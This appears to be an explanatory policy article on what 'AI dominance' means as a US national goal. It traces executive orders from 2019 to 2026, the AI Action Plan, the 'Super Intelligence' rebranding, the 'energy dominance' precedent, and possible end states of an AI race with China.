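# What "AI dominance" means as a US national policy goal

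## Which documents make AI dominance US policy?

AI dominance is the stated goal of US policy on artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump adopted it on January 23, 2025, three days into his second term, by signing Executive Order 14179. He and his officials have since repeated it in a national strategy and further orders, usually as the prize in a race with China as the main rival. The orders and the strategy don't define "dominance" or the point at which the race would be over.

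### The order of January 2025

Section 2 of Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

The order does not define "dominance". Section 3 defines only "artificial intelligence", using the meaning Congress gave it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal summary on Mondaq, describes this as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set.

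This gap matters because the rest of the order depends on section 2. Section 4 gave three White House officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving the policy. Section 5 required the same officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Trump had already revoked. They had to identify actions that were "inconsistent with" the dominance policy or might "present obstacles to" it, and agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. From the first day, officials therefore had to judge whether a rule stood in the way of dominance without a definition of the term.

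### Whom the policy binds

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. According to Blank Rome Government Relations' *President Donald Trump Executive Order Tracker*, the Constitution does not address such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Presidents issue them under a long-accepted view that the power is part of the office. ETO AGORA, in *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly classes Executive Order 14179 as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector.

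Agencies must follow the policy, but Section 6 of the order sets limits. It leaves their statutory powers unchanged, makes the work depend on money that Congress appropriates, and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government. Because of that last provision, judges will rarely have to decide what dominance means.

Companies have no duty to pursue dominance. An agency can regulate them only by using powers it has under other laws. For example, the Commerce Department can refuse a license to export AI chips because Congress gave it that power.

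Congress isn't bound by a president's view of what AI dominance requires, and it may set a different policy. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to write stricter chip export rules into the annual defense bill. If such a bill becomes law, it overrides any executive order that conflicts with it. A later president could also change the policy without Congress, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order.

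### The AI Action Plan

The plan that section 4 called for, "Winning the Race", came out on July 23, 2025. The order had assigned it to the president's assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who held those posts when the plan came out, signed its introduction. Rubio was also secretary of state.

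The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists three pillars:

- "Accelerating Innovation" is mostly about removing regulation, speeding up the use of AI and supporting research.
- "Building AI Infrastructure" is about data centers, chip factories and the electricity to run them.
- "Leading International Diplomacy and Security" covers selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced technology from adversaries.

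The plan sets out more than 90 federal actions under these headings. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science program rounds this up to "nearly a hundred" and calls the plan a policy agenda. That label is fair because the plan is a list of recommendations, most of which need an order, a rule or a budget line before they take effect. On the day of its release, Trump signed three orders on AI exports, data center permits and what he calls "woke AI" in government.

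In a preface to the plan, Trump set a higher aim than the January order had, writing that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) treats this line as the stated goal of US AI policy. The website comes closest to giving a reason for the goal, stating that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits, but it still gives no threshold for dominance.

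### Later orders

Four later orders carry the goal into particular fields.

- July 23, 2025, AI exports: *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* puts the government behind sales of complete American AI systems to foreign buyers.
- November 24, 2025, AI for science: the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) opens by placing America in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI development.
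- December 11, 2025, state AI laws: this order repeats the January formula and ties it to a light national framework in place of state rules, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*.
- June 2, 2026, advanced AI security: in the Federal Register (2026), Executive Order 14409 promises a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance".

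The Genesis Mission order sets up a computing system called the American Science and Security Platform, which the government is assembling under Energy Secretary Chris Wright. According to CIO Dive, the platform combines high-performance computing, AI tools for modeling and analysis, secure access to federal scientific data, and software that helps researchers run experiments. The supercomputers and much of the data come from the national laboratories. By September 2026 the government had announced more than $5 billion for the mission, according to a White House statement that the Azerbaijani outlet 1news.az relays in *Белый дом* ("The White House").

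These texts differ on whether the United States already has dominance. The January order aims to "sustain" it, which assumes that it exists. In Trump's preface the country is to "achieve" it, and the website describes a race to do so, which implies that nobody has it yet. The texts also differ on what the country is supposed to dominate. In the January 2025 order it was AI, and in the preface it was technology in general. In the December order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leadership in AI will promote American "dominance across many domains", which makes AI a means to dominance beyond AI itself. Loose drafting probably explains part of this, since purpose clauses attract strong words, but officials have little other guidance on what to aim for.

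### Terms the documents rely on

The *AI stack* is the set of layers that an AI service needs: chips and data centers, data, models, security measures and applications. A country can be strong in one layer and weak in another, which is one reason "ahead in AI" is hard to define.

*Compute* is the processing power developers use to train and run AI models. It depends on advanced chips and electricity, which are both scarce, so governments can count it and compete for it more easily than they can with ideas.

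A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label once enough better ones appear. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. After the release, nobody can recall the copies.

*Export controls* are legal limits on selling or transferring a technology abroad. They often work through licenses, which the Commerce Department can grant, refuse or attach conditions to. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that face extra restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, to the list on November 23, 2026. The company faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

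*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Researchers use *superintelligence* to mean AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Until September 2026, a reader could assume that a government document used "superintelligence" in the same sense.

### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025. On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would switch to the term "super intelligence". The State Department then told its diplomats to make the change. A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

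The order's full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Section 3 defines SI by pointing to the same statute that Executive Order 14179 used to define AI, so the two names legally cover exactly the same things, including spam filters.

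Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, points out that superintelligence already referred to intelligence surpassing that of humans, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that idea. The order's purpose section presents the new name as a description of how powerful frontier systems have become, but its definition includes every system that the old term covered.

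Hendrix quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins." This could mean leading a broad industry that already exists, in the order's sense, or being first to build a machine that outthinks humanity, in the researchers' sense. Those are very different contests, with different endpoints and dangers.

Dates can also cause confusion, because the order leaves earlier regulations, orders and contracts unchanged. Executive Order 14179 still promises AI dominance, while newer papers refer to winning in SI. Statutes also keep the old term. But the White House now applies the new term to past policies too, calling Biden's AI policies SI policies in the statement that 1news.az relays. Readers can take SI to mean ordinary AI in any federal text written since September 29, 2026, unless the context clearly indicates otherwise.

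Even that rule may not last. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities its purpose section describes. The law firm Arnold & Porter stresses in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that only Congress can change the statutory definition, and that a broader or narrower one could alter which products fall under existing AI laws. Trump has not ordered a definition of dominance.

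The renaming also shows the limits of an executive order. Arnold & Porter find that the order places no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. Trump tried to go further in late November, when he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times reports in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

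### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day Trump signed the renaming order, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments. Five days later, on October 4, 2026, he announced the Super Intelligence Force to follow up on the accord and, in his words, "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". CBS News reports in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* that the force will also handle relations with industry, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

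Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice taking part from outside government.

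The Force first met on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027. *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (CNA) describes three committees. Michael's committee covers reporting and response, including how AI companies should warn the government of breaches. Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate group on carrying out the accord.

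According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Democrats such as Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. The task force must give Trump a report by the end of its term. The Hindustan Times lists the report's topics as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harms of too much regulation. The list does not include what would count as the US winning.

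## What changed when "leadership" became "dominance"?

In February 2019, during his first term, Trump signed a policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position" in AI. In January 2025, he signed a policy that kept those verbs but replaced "leadership position" with "dominance".

The size of the lead the US wanted changed little when "leadership" became "dominance", because Biden's officials already wanted the largest lead they could get in the chips that AI needs. But Trump dropped safeguards as a condition of leading and added the aim of getting the rest of the world to use American AI.

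### Leadership in Trump's first term

In Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), Trump called the United States "the world leader" in AI research and deployment. He wanted to keep that position for the sake of the economy and national security, and so that AI would develop around the world in line with American values. He gave no measure of the lead. He also named no rivals, but said the government had to stop "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" from acquiring critical American technology.

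Trump attached five principles to this goal. The government had to:

- drive technological breakthroughs
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to safe testing and use
- train workers
- foster public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy
- open foreign markets to American AI companies while guarding critical technology

The instructions to agencies reflected the principle on civil liberties and privacy. For example, agencies that gave AI researchers more access to federal data had to identify the privacy, safety and security protections that applied.

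"Leadership" was no better defined than "dominance" is now. The 2019 order doesn't define it, though it does define "open data" and, rather oddly, "artificial intelligence" as the full extent of federal investments in AI.

### Leadership under Biden

Biden's officials treated the US lead as something the country could lose. In July 2021 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke at a summit of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress. He warned that long-term US leadership in technology "is not assured" (White House transcript, 2021). He wanted to reverse a decades-long decline in federal research spending and work out "rules of the road" with allies.

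Sullivan went much further on September 16, 2022, when he said that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ..." (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said it was no longer enough to follow what he called a "sliding scale", under which the United States had long stayed only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. That approach let competitors advance as American products improved, provided the gap remained.

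AI depends on both logic chips, which do calculations, and memory chips, which hold data. But Sullivan was talking about export controls on certain technologies, and he did not apply the new rule to AI as a whole. For computing in general, including AI, he asked only for "leadership".

Sullivan also argued that export controls could serve a second purpose by harming adversaries and, over time, weakening their forces. His example was Russia, which the United States and its allies had cut off from advanced technology earlier that year. He claimed that Russia was now putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. Holding rivals back was therefore part of US strategy more than two years before Trump's dominance order.

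Biden opened his main AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), by describing AI's potential for "both promise and peril". He wrote that responsible use could make the world more prosperous, productive, innovative and secure, while irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, push workers out of jobs and threaten national security. This opening emphasizes how people use AI and doesn't mention a contest with other countries.

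A year later, Biden (2024) returned to the theme of competition in a memorandum to the security agencies, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He set the objective that the country "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and warned that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon devote resources that US developers couldn't match without government support. He also came closer than anyone else in this period to defining success, which would be measured by the "preeminence" of American technology and by US leadership in building global norms and in institutions based on international law, human rights and democratic values.

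In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Biden's economic adviser put the security case more narrowly, describing the lead in the most advanced AI models as vital for the US to keep for its national security (Brainard, 2024). Outside the government, Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, read the memorandum as proof that the administration took seriously the threat of losing "the global AI race". So talk of an AI race was common in Washington before Trump returned to office.

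### Both words in 2025

Trump kept using "leadership" in 2025. His January order uses "dominance" only once, in the policy sentence, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces several of his AI orders. The order's title refers to American "leadership", and its purpose section refers to maintaining "this leadership", being "the global leader" and retaining "global leadership".

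The White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (July 2025) uses the words the other way around. Its purpose section is about securing "our continued technological dominance", while its policy sentence is about preserving and extending "American leadership in AI". The drafters probably had no strict distinction in mind, since they swapped the words between the two policy sentences.

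Vice President JD Vance didn't use the word "dominance" in his first major speech on AI, which he gave at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, less than three weeks after Trump signed the January order. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he called the United States "the leader in AI" and promised to keep it that way. The closest he came to saying "dominance" was a warning against letting AI become "dominated by massive players" who would use it to censor people. The AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) nevertheless said he spoke of maintaining US "dominance", which suggests that reporters also treated "leadership" and "dominance" as equivalent.

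The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Who is to be ahead of whom | By how much | For what purpose | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | The US, ahead of "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" | No figure | Economic and national security; AI that fits American values | Public trust, civil liberties, privacy |
| Sullivan's speech (2022) | The US, working with allies, ahead of a competitor "determined to overtake" it | In chips and similar technologies, as far as possible | National security and prosperity | Cooperation with allies; American values |
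| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | No rival in the opening lines | No figure | Prosperity, productivity, innovation, security | Responsible use |
| Biden's memorandum (2024) | The US, ahead of "strategic competitors" | No figure; "preserve and expand" advantages | National security, democratic values, worldwide benefits | Safety testing, human rights, civil liberties, global norms |
| Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) | The US, ahead of everyone ("global") | "Dominance", with no definition | Human flourishing, economic competitiveness, national security | AI free from "ideological bias" |
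| AI exports order (July 2025) | The US, ahead of "adversaries" | "Dominance" and "leadership", with no definition of either | Growth, security, ties with allies, less reliance on adversaries' AI | Compliance with export controls |

### The precedent of "energy dominance"

Trump had already used "dominance" as a policy goal for energy. The Morning Consult opinion piece *How America Can Get to Energy Dominance Over China and Russia* traces the phrase "American energy dominance" to a 2016 campaign speech in Bismarck, North Dakota. By June 2017, cabinet members were repeating it so often that Slate's *Donald Trump Wants "American Energy Dominance." What Is That?* (2017) called it a new "buzzword".

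Perry, Zinke and Pruitt, who ran the Energy Department, the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, explained "energy dominance" in a 2017 newspaper article, *Paving the path to U.S. energy dominance*. They wrote that an energy-dominant America would be self-reliant and would export to markets around the world, which would increase its "leadership and influence". They wrote that getting there meant "getting government out of the way".

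The White House's *President Trump Vows to Usher in Golden Era of American Energy Dominance* lists six measures from Trump, four of which concern foreign customers: financing for coal plants overseas, an oil pipeline to Mexico, talks on selling natural gas to South Korea, and permits to export more gas from Louisiana. The other two are a review of nuclear energy policy and a new program for offshore drilling leases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America's Energy Potential* (2017) cites withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement as one way Trump had removed "roadblocks".

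The energy industry was already doing well without a push for "dominance". The trade magazine E&P pointed out at the time that exports had surged despite existing regulations. In *Trump's 'Energy Dominance' Push Ignores Some Important Realities* (Lavelle and Cushman, 2017), analysts dismissed the phrase as a new name for old rhetoric.

The White House (2017) eventually defined energy dominance in the National Security Strategy of December 2017, as America's "central position in the global energy system" as "a leading producer, consumer, and innovator". This is a modest standard, because a country can be *a* leading producer alongside others and without anyone depending on it. The American Interest's *Trump Teases Reasonable Energy Policy* (2017) noted that the definition was milder than the rhetoric around it.

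The same 2017 strategy uses the word "dominance" for energy but not for AI. It lists AI among emerging technologies, under a heading about leading in research and innovation, and the stated aim is to maintain a "competitive advantage".

The 2025 AI orders don't cite energy dominance, so the link between the two policies is an inference, but their methods are very similar. Trump removed regulations and promoted exports in both cases. In 2017 American energy was supposed to protect allies from countries that "use energy to coerce", and in 2025 American AI was supposed to reduce the world's dependence on adversaries' technology. The AI Action Plan also uses the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", a play on the Republican campaign slogan "Drill, baby, drill".

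The 2017 definition of energy dominance is much less useful for understanding the goal itself. Applied to AI, it would require only that the United States hold a central position as a leading developer and user, which Trump said in 2019 it already had. In his preface to the Action Plan, he calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, which is stronger than anything in that definition.

### Is the goal a bigger lead?

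Sullivan's 2022 speech is the best evidence that "dominance" is only a stronger word for the same goal as "leadership". He had already replaced the goal of a fixed, relative lead in chips with a lead "as large as possible". That goal gives officials no point at which to stop, and neither does "dominance", which nobody has defined. Biden's 2024 memorandum also aimed to "preserve and expand" US advantages in AI as a whole, which is hard to distinguish from Trump's "sustain and enhance".

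The two goals still differ somewhat. Sullivan asked for the largest possible lead only in certain technologies and tied it to export controls, while Trump's order covers all of AI. "Dominance" can also mean that other countries have to follow or depend on the strongest one, whereas a leader may simply be ahead. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objected to the word for a similar reason. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), he agreed that the United States should extend its advantage but saw a tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology.

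Neither president put a number on the lead, so the new word gave agencies no new target.

### Safeguards stop being a condition

The change is much clearer in what officials had to do while pursuing the lead. Biden's memorandum said that building the means to test AI and reduce its risks was "essential" to "preserving United States AI leadership". Its reasoning was that the country had led in earlier technologies partly by developing the tests and standards that let people around the world adopt them safely. Biden told the Commerce Department to run voluntary tests of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

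The purpose section of Trump's January order described certain existing policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". The order called for a review of Biden-era actions and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Its policy sentence does not mention civil liberties, privacy or public trust, which Trump's 2019 policy did, so the order breaks with his own earlier policy as well as Biden's.

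He did add a different condition. According to the purpose section, developers must build AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to maintain US leadership. Protection from political slant replaced protection from accidents and abuse, which had been the condition in the earlier texts.

Vance argued for this shift at a summit in Paris, where he said that he had not come to discuss AI safety and that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected the motives of large companies that ask for safety rules, since such rules can protect them from smaller competitors. Shivaram (2025) described the speech as a clear departure from the Biden administration's approach in an NPR report, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*.

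Vance still supported some safeguards. Near the end of his speech, he said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", although "focus matters". He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from gaining dangerous capabilities. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage found this part heartening. He wrote in *Emergency blog post* that some of the speech's main themes, including the US commitment to leading in AI, were roughly what people had expected. Security against foreign rivals therefore survived the change of government better than safeguards for the public did.

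Data center permits show the same change on a smaller scale. Biden's memorandum told officials to speed up approvals for AI infrastructure in ways consistent with US goals on climate risk. Trump's July 2025 order on data centers has the same aim but no climate condition. It eases environmental reviews, and the infrastructure it supports includes gas turbines and coal power equipment. It opens by announcing a golden age of "technological dominance".

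Policy on foreign talent also changed. Biden had made it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the United States, because the AI industry owed much of its strength to immigrants. Vance instead paired AI with a "worker first approach to immigration" and promised that America would have the best trained workforce in the world.

### Worldwide adoption becomes an aim

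Before 2025, US administrations already wanted American companies to sell AI abroad. One of the five principles in Trump's 2019 order included opening markets for American AI companies. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan said work with allies on 5G telecommunications equipment would promote "existing U.S. and allied technological advantages".

The exports order goes beyond open markets, stating in its purpose section that the United States must "not only lead" in developing AI but also ensure that other countries adopt American technologies, standards and governance models. Success therefore depends on what foreign customers choose as well as what American laboratories can build. The United States could have the best models and still fall short if most other countries ran their hospitals and schools on Chinese ones. This requirement is the best textual evidence that "dominance" means something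 different from "leadership", even though the order uses both words.

Janet Egan, another CNAS researcher, described the same shift in method in the think tank's commentary on the Action Plan. She wrote that Biden's efforts to protect the US lead had relied heavily on controlling exports of advanced chips, while Trump's approach promotes American AI overseas.

The aim was already visible in Paris. Vance's first point was that American AI should remain "the gold standard" worldwide and that the United States should be the "partner of choice" for other countries. He offered cooperation but warned that partnering with authoritarian suppliers meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He also said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

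The United States also changed how it hoped to shape the rules for AI. Biden's memorandum relied on international institutions and on norms that many countries would develop together. The exports order promotes American governance models along with American products. At the Paris summit, more than 60 nations signed a joint statement on AI, but the United States did not (AP, 2025).

The timing makes it hard to attribute this change to the word itself. The January order introduced "dominance" but doesn't mention exports or foreign users, so officials could not have known from it that dominance would depend on customers abroad. Vance raised that subject in February without using the word, and Trump did not connect the two until July.

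## What would count as having won?

An end state is the condition of the world in which a policy goal counts as achieved. US officials and their advisers have described at least five for AI dominance:

- The world runs mostly on American AI.
- American companies have the most capable models.
- The US military gets more out of AI than any rival does.
- The United States has AI so powerful that no other country can resist it.
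- The United States stays ahead indefinitely, with no finish.

Only AI too powerful for anyone to resist would settle the contest for good, and Trump's best-known AI adviser has played down that prospect. The United States could win in any of the other four senses and later lose its lead, so "winning" in those senses means being ahead at a particular time.

| End state | What would show that the US had reached it | Could the US lose it again? | Could a rival have it too? |
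|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI ecosystem or market share | A US share above a set threshold, such as 80% | Yes, if customers switch | Not in the same market, but a rival could lead in another layer of the AI stack |
| Most capable models | US models at the top of agreed tests | Yes, after a single rival release | Yes, on different tests |
| Military edge | US forces gaining more from AI than rivals do, in exercises or in war | Yes, as rivals adopt similar tools | Yes, in different kinds of warfare |
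| Decisive strategic advantage | Rivals unable to resist US demands | Probably not | No |
| Indefinite lead | Nothing final, only that the US is ahead today | Yes, at any time | No, except on a different measure |

### The largest ecosystem

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio put size first in their introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Their line about "the largest AI ecosystem" also appears on the government's AI website. They didn't explain how to measure an ecosystem. "Largest" is also a low standard, since a country with 40% of the market would meet it if its rivals had 35% and 25%.

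Sacks had offered a much more demanding test six weeks earlier, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on June 10, 2025. He said that if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years' time, "that means that we won", as MeriTalk reported. This is unusually precise for an official statement about the AI race, with both a threshold and a date, mid-2030. Sacks also described defeat, saying that an 80% share for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, would mean "we did something very, very wrong" (Washington Examiner, *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*).

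But Sacks has applied the 80% to different things. At the Amazon event it was a share of computing power, and in the Washington Examiner's report it was American companies' share of the AI market. In a third version, which Kahl and Mitre quote in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, it was the share of the world that uses the American "tech stack". These shares can diverge. Suppose a data center in Malaysia runs a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips. It adds to the American share of computing power, but its customers are using a Chinese model.

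The test also leaves out a wide range of outcomes between winning and losing. If American companies had 60% of the market in 2030 and Chinese companies had 30%, neither side would have won or lost under Sacks's test.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, agreed with Sacks in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". He told an Axios event that the race covered chips, models and applications, and that the aim was for most of the world to use American versions of all three. He suggested counting the tokens, or chunks of text, that models process for their users. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) called this "aspirational", because use of Chinese systems is hard to measure. Counting would be especially hard for open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without telling anyone.

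A large market share can also shrink. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) cite the view that customers treat AI models as interchangeable and switch between them for cost or convenience. If that is right, the United States could pass Sacks's test in 2030 and fail it in 2032.

### The most capable models

The Action Plan's section on innovation opens by stating that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The same sentence calls for leadership in applying AI, so the Plan evidently doesn't treat having the best models as enough.

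This end state is relatively easy to check, because anyone with access to two models can compare them. It is also easy to lose. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks noted that a Chinese model had never topped that ranking before. He placed it only "at or near the frontier" on other tests, so which country had the best model that week depended on the test.

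Making test scores the goal can also make them less reliable. In the Atlantic Council's collection of reactions to the plan (Brookie, Herr and colleagues), Esteban Ponce de León of the council, a Washington think tank, warned that pressure to prove superiority would tempt developers to tune their models to the tests, producing systems that score well but are less capable than they look.

The plan sets a separate aim for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It calls for America to have "leading open models" because such models could become global standards in parts of business and research. Caleb Withers, a researcher who commented on the plan for CNAS, thought Chinese open-weight models were ahead at the time in both capability and use. The United States can therefore have the best model in the world and still be behind in open-weight models.

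### A military edge

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) states that the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively if the United States is to "maintain its global military preeminence". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in his January 9, 2026, AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He quoted the policy sentence of Trump's January 2025 order and turned it into a goal of "Military AI Dominance", which he planned to reach by making the military an "AI-first" force.

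Hegseth's strategy has many more numbers than Trump's order. He wanted the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also launched seven lead projects, including a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, and asked for monthly reports on how fast each was putting AI into use.

These numbers measure how fast the department is moving, but officials would have to compare the US and Chinese militaries to show an American lead. The Action Plan recommends regularly assessing how far the security agencies of the US, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. Vivek Chilukuri, writing for CNAS, called the lack of such comparisons a major gap in US policy on new technology, since intelligence agencies usually study foreign countries while the Commerce Department studies American industry.

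Even a proven edge might not last. Arbel and Tokson argue that new weapons have historically given one country an advantage only until others copied them, and that software should spread even faster. They concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, huge investments and know-how that is hard to write down, and most AI software needs none of these.

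Two countries can also have an edge at the same time. One might be better at using AI to analyze intelligence and the other at building cheap autonomous drones, and only a war would show which mattered more. Hegseth didn't expect a final result, and told his commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future".

### A decisive strategic advantage

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow "complete world domination". In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute quotes the writer Dan Wang on how superintelligence might provide such an advantage. A superintelligent system could cripple a rival's military command systems through cyberattacks, or it could keep improving itself until its owner's scientific lead became too large for anyone to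 close.

The best-known official proposal of this kind came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority in a system that makes companies fill certain government orders ahead of others.

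The commission's definition of AGI leaves it unclear what would count as acquiring it. In one sentence, the commission said AGI would be "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched the best humans would meet the first half of the definition but not the second.

A more serious problem is that a country could acquire AGI without gaining a decisive advantage from it. If the United States built AGI first, China could build it a few months later. The commission recommended "U.S. AGI leadership" without claiming that AGI would let the United States dominate China, but others did make that claim. In a 2024 essay series that reportedly influenced Washington policy circles, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military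 advantage".

Such an advantage would also be hard to prove. A government that believed it could overpower every rival might be wrong, and it could find out only by trying or by threatening them and seeing whether they obeyed. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military win would require the United States to conquer its competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted for good. They think anyone who wants this should say so openly, because most people understand winning a race to mean something very different. People also disagree about whether AI could give any country this much power.

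The administration has not clearly adopted this end state. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" about AI. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarizes his argument that one model was unlikely to dominate the others because power was spread among several strong competitors. Sacks added that this could change. His argument concerned competing companies, five of them American, so it doesn't rule out the United States as a whole gaining a decisive advantage over China. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single laboratory's breakthrough will decide everything.

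### A lead with no finish

The language of the main documents best fits an open-ended lead. The January 2025 order calls for sustaining dominance and Trump's preface to the Action Plan calls for maintaining it, and neither goal has an endpoint. The plan also calls for turning America's current advantage into "an enduring global alliance".

No observation could show that the United States had completed this task. Officials could only confirm each year that the country was still ahead, and to do that they would need one of the other measures. The word "unchallenged" in Trump's preface makes the standard even harder to meet. Taken literally, the word means the United States would fall short whenever a foreign company released a model that could compete with American ones, even if the American models were better.

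### The space race analogy

The Action Plan's introduction says the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race." The comparison was already popular. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", according to The Hill, referring to the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957.

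The analogy helps explain why a government might suddenly spend a lot of money on technology, but it is a poor guide to what winning means. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him safely home before the end of the decade. The goal was easy to understand, and in July 1969 it was clear that NASA had achieved it. Nobody could reverse that achievement, so the United States had still won even after it stopped sending people to the Moon in 1972.

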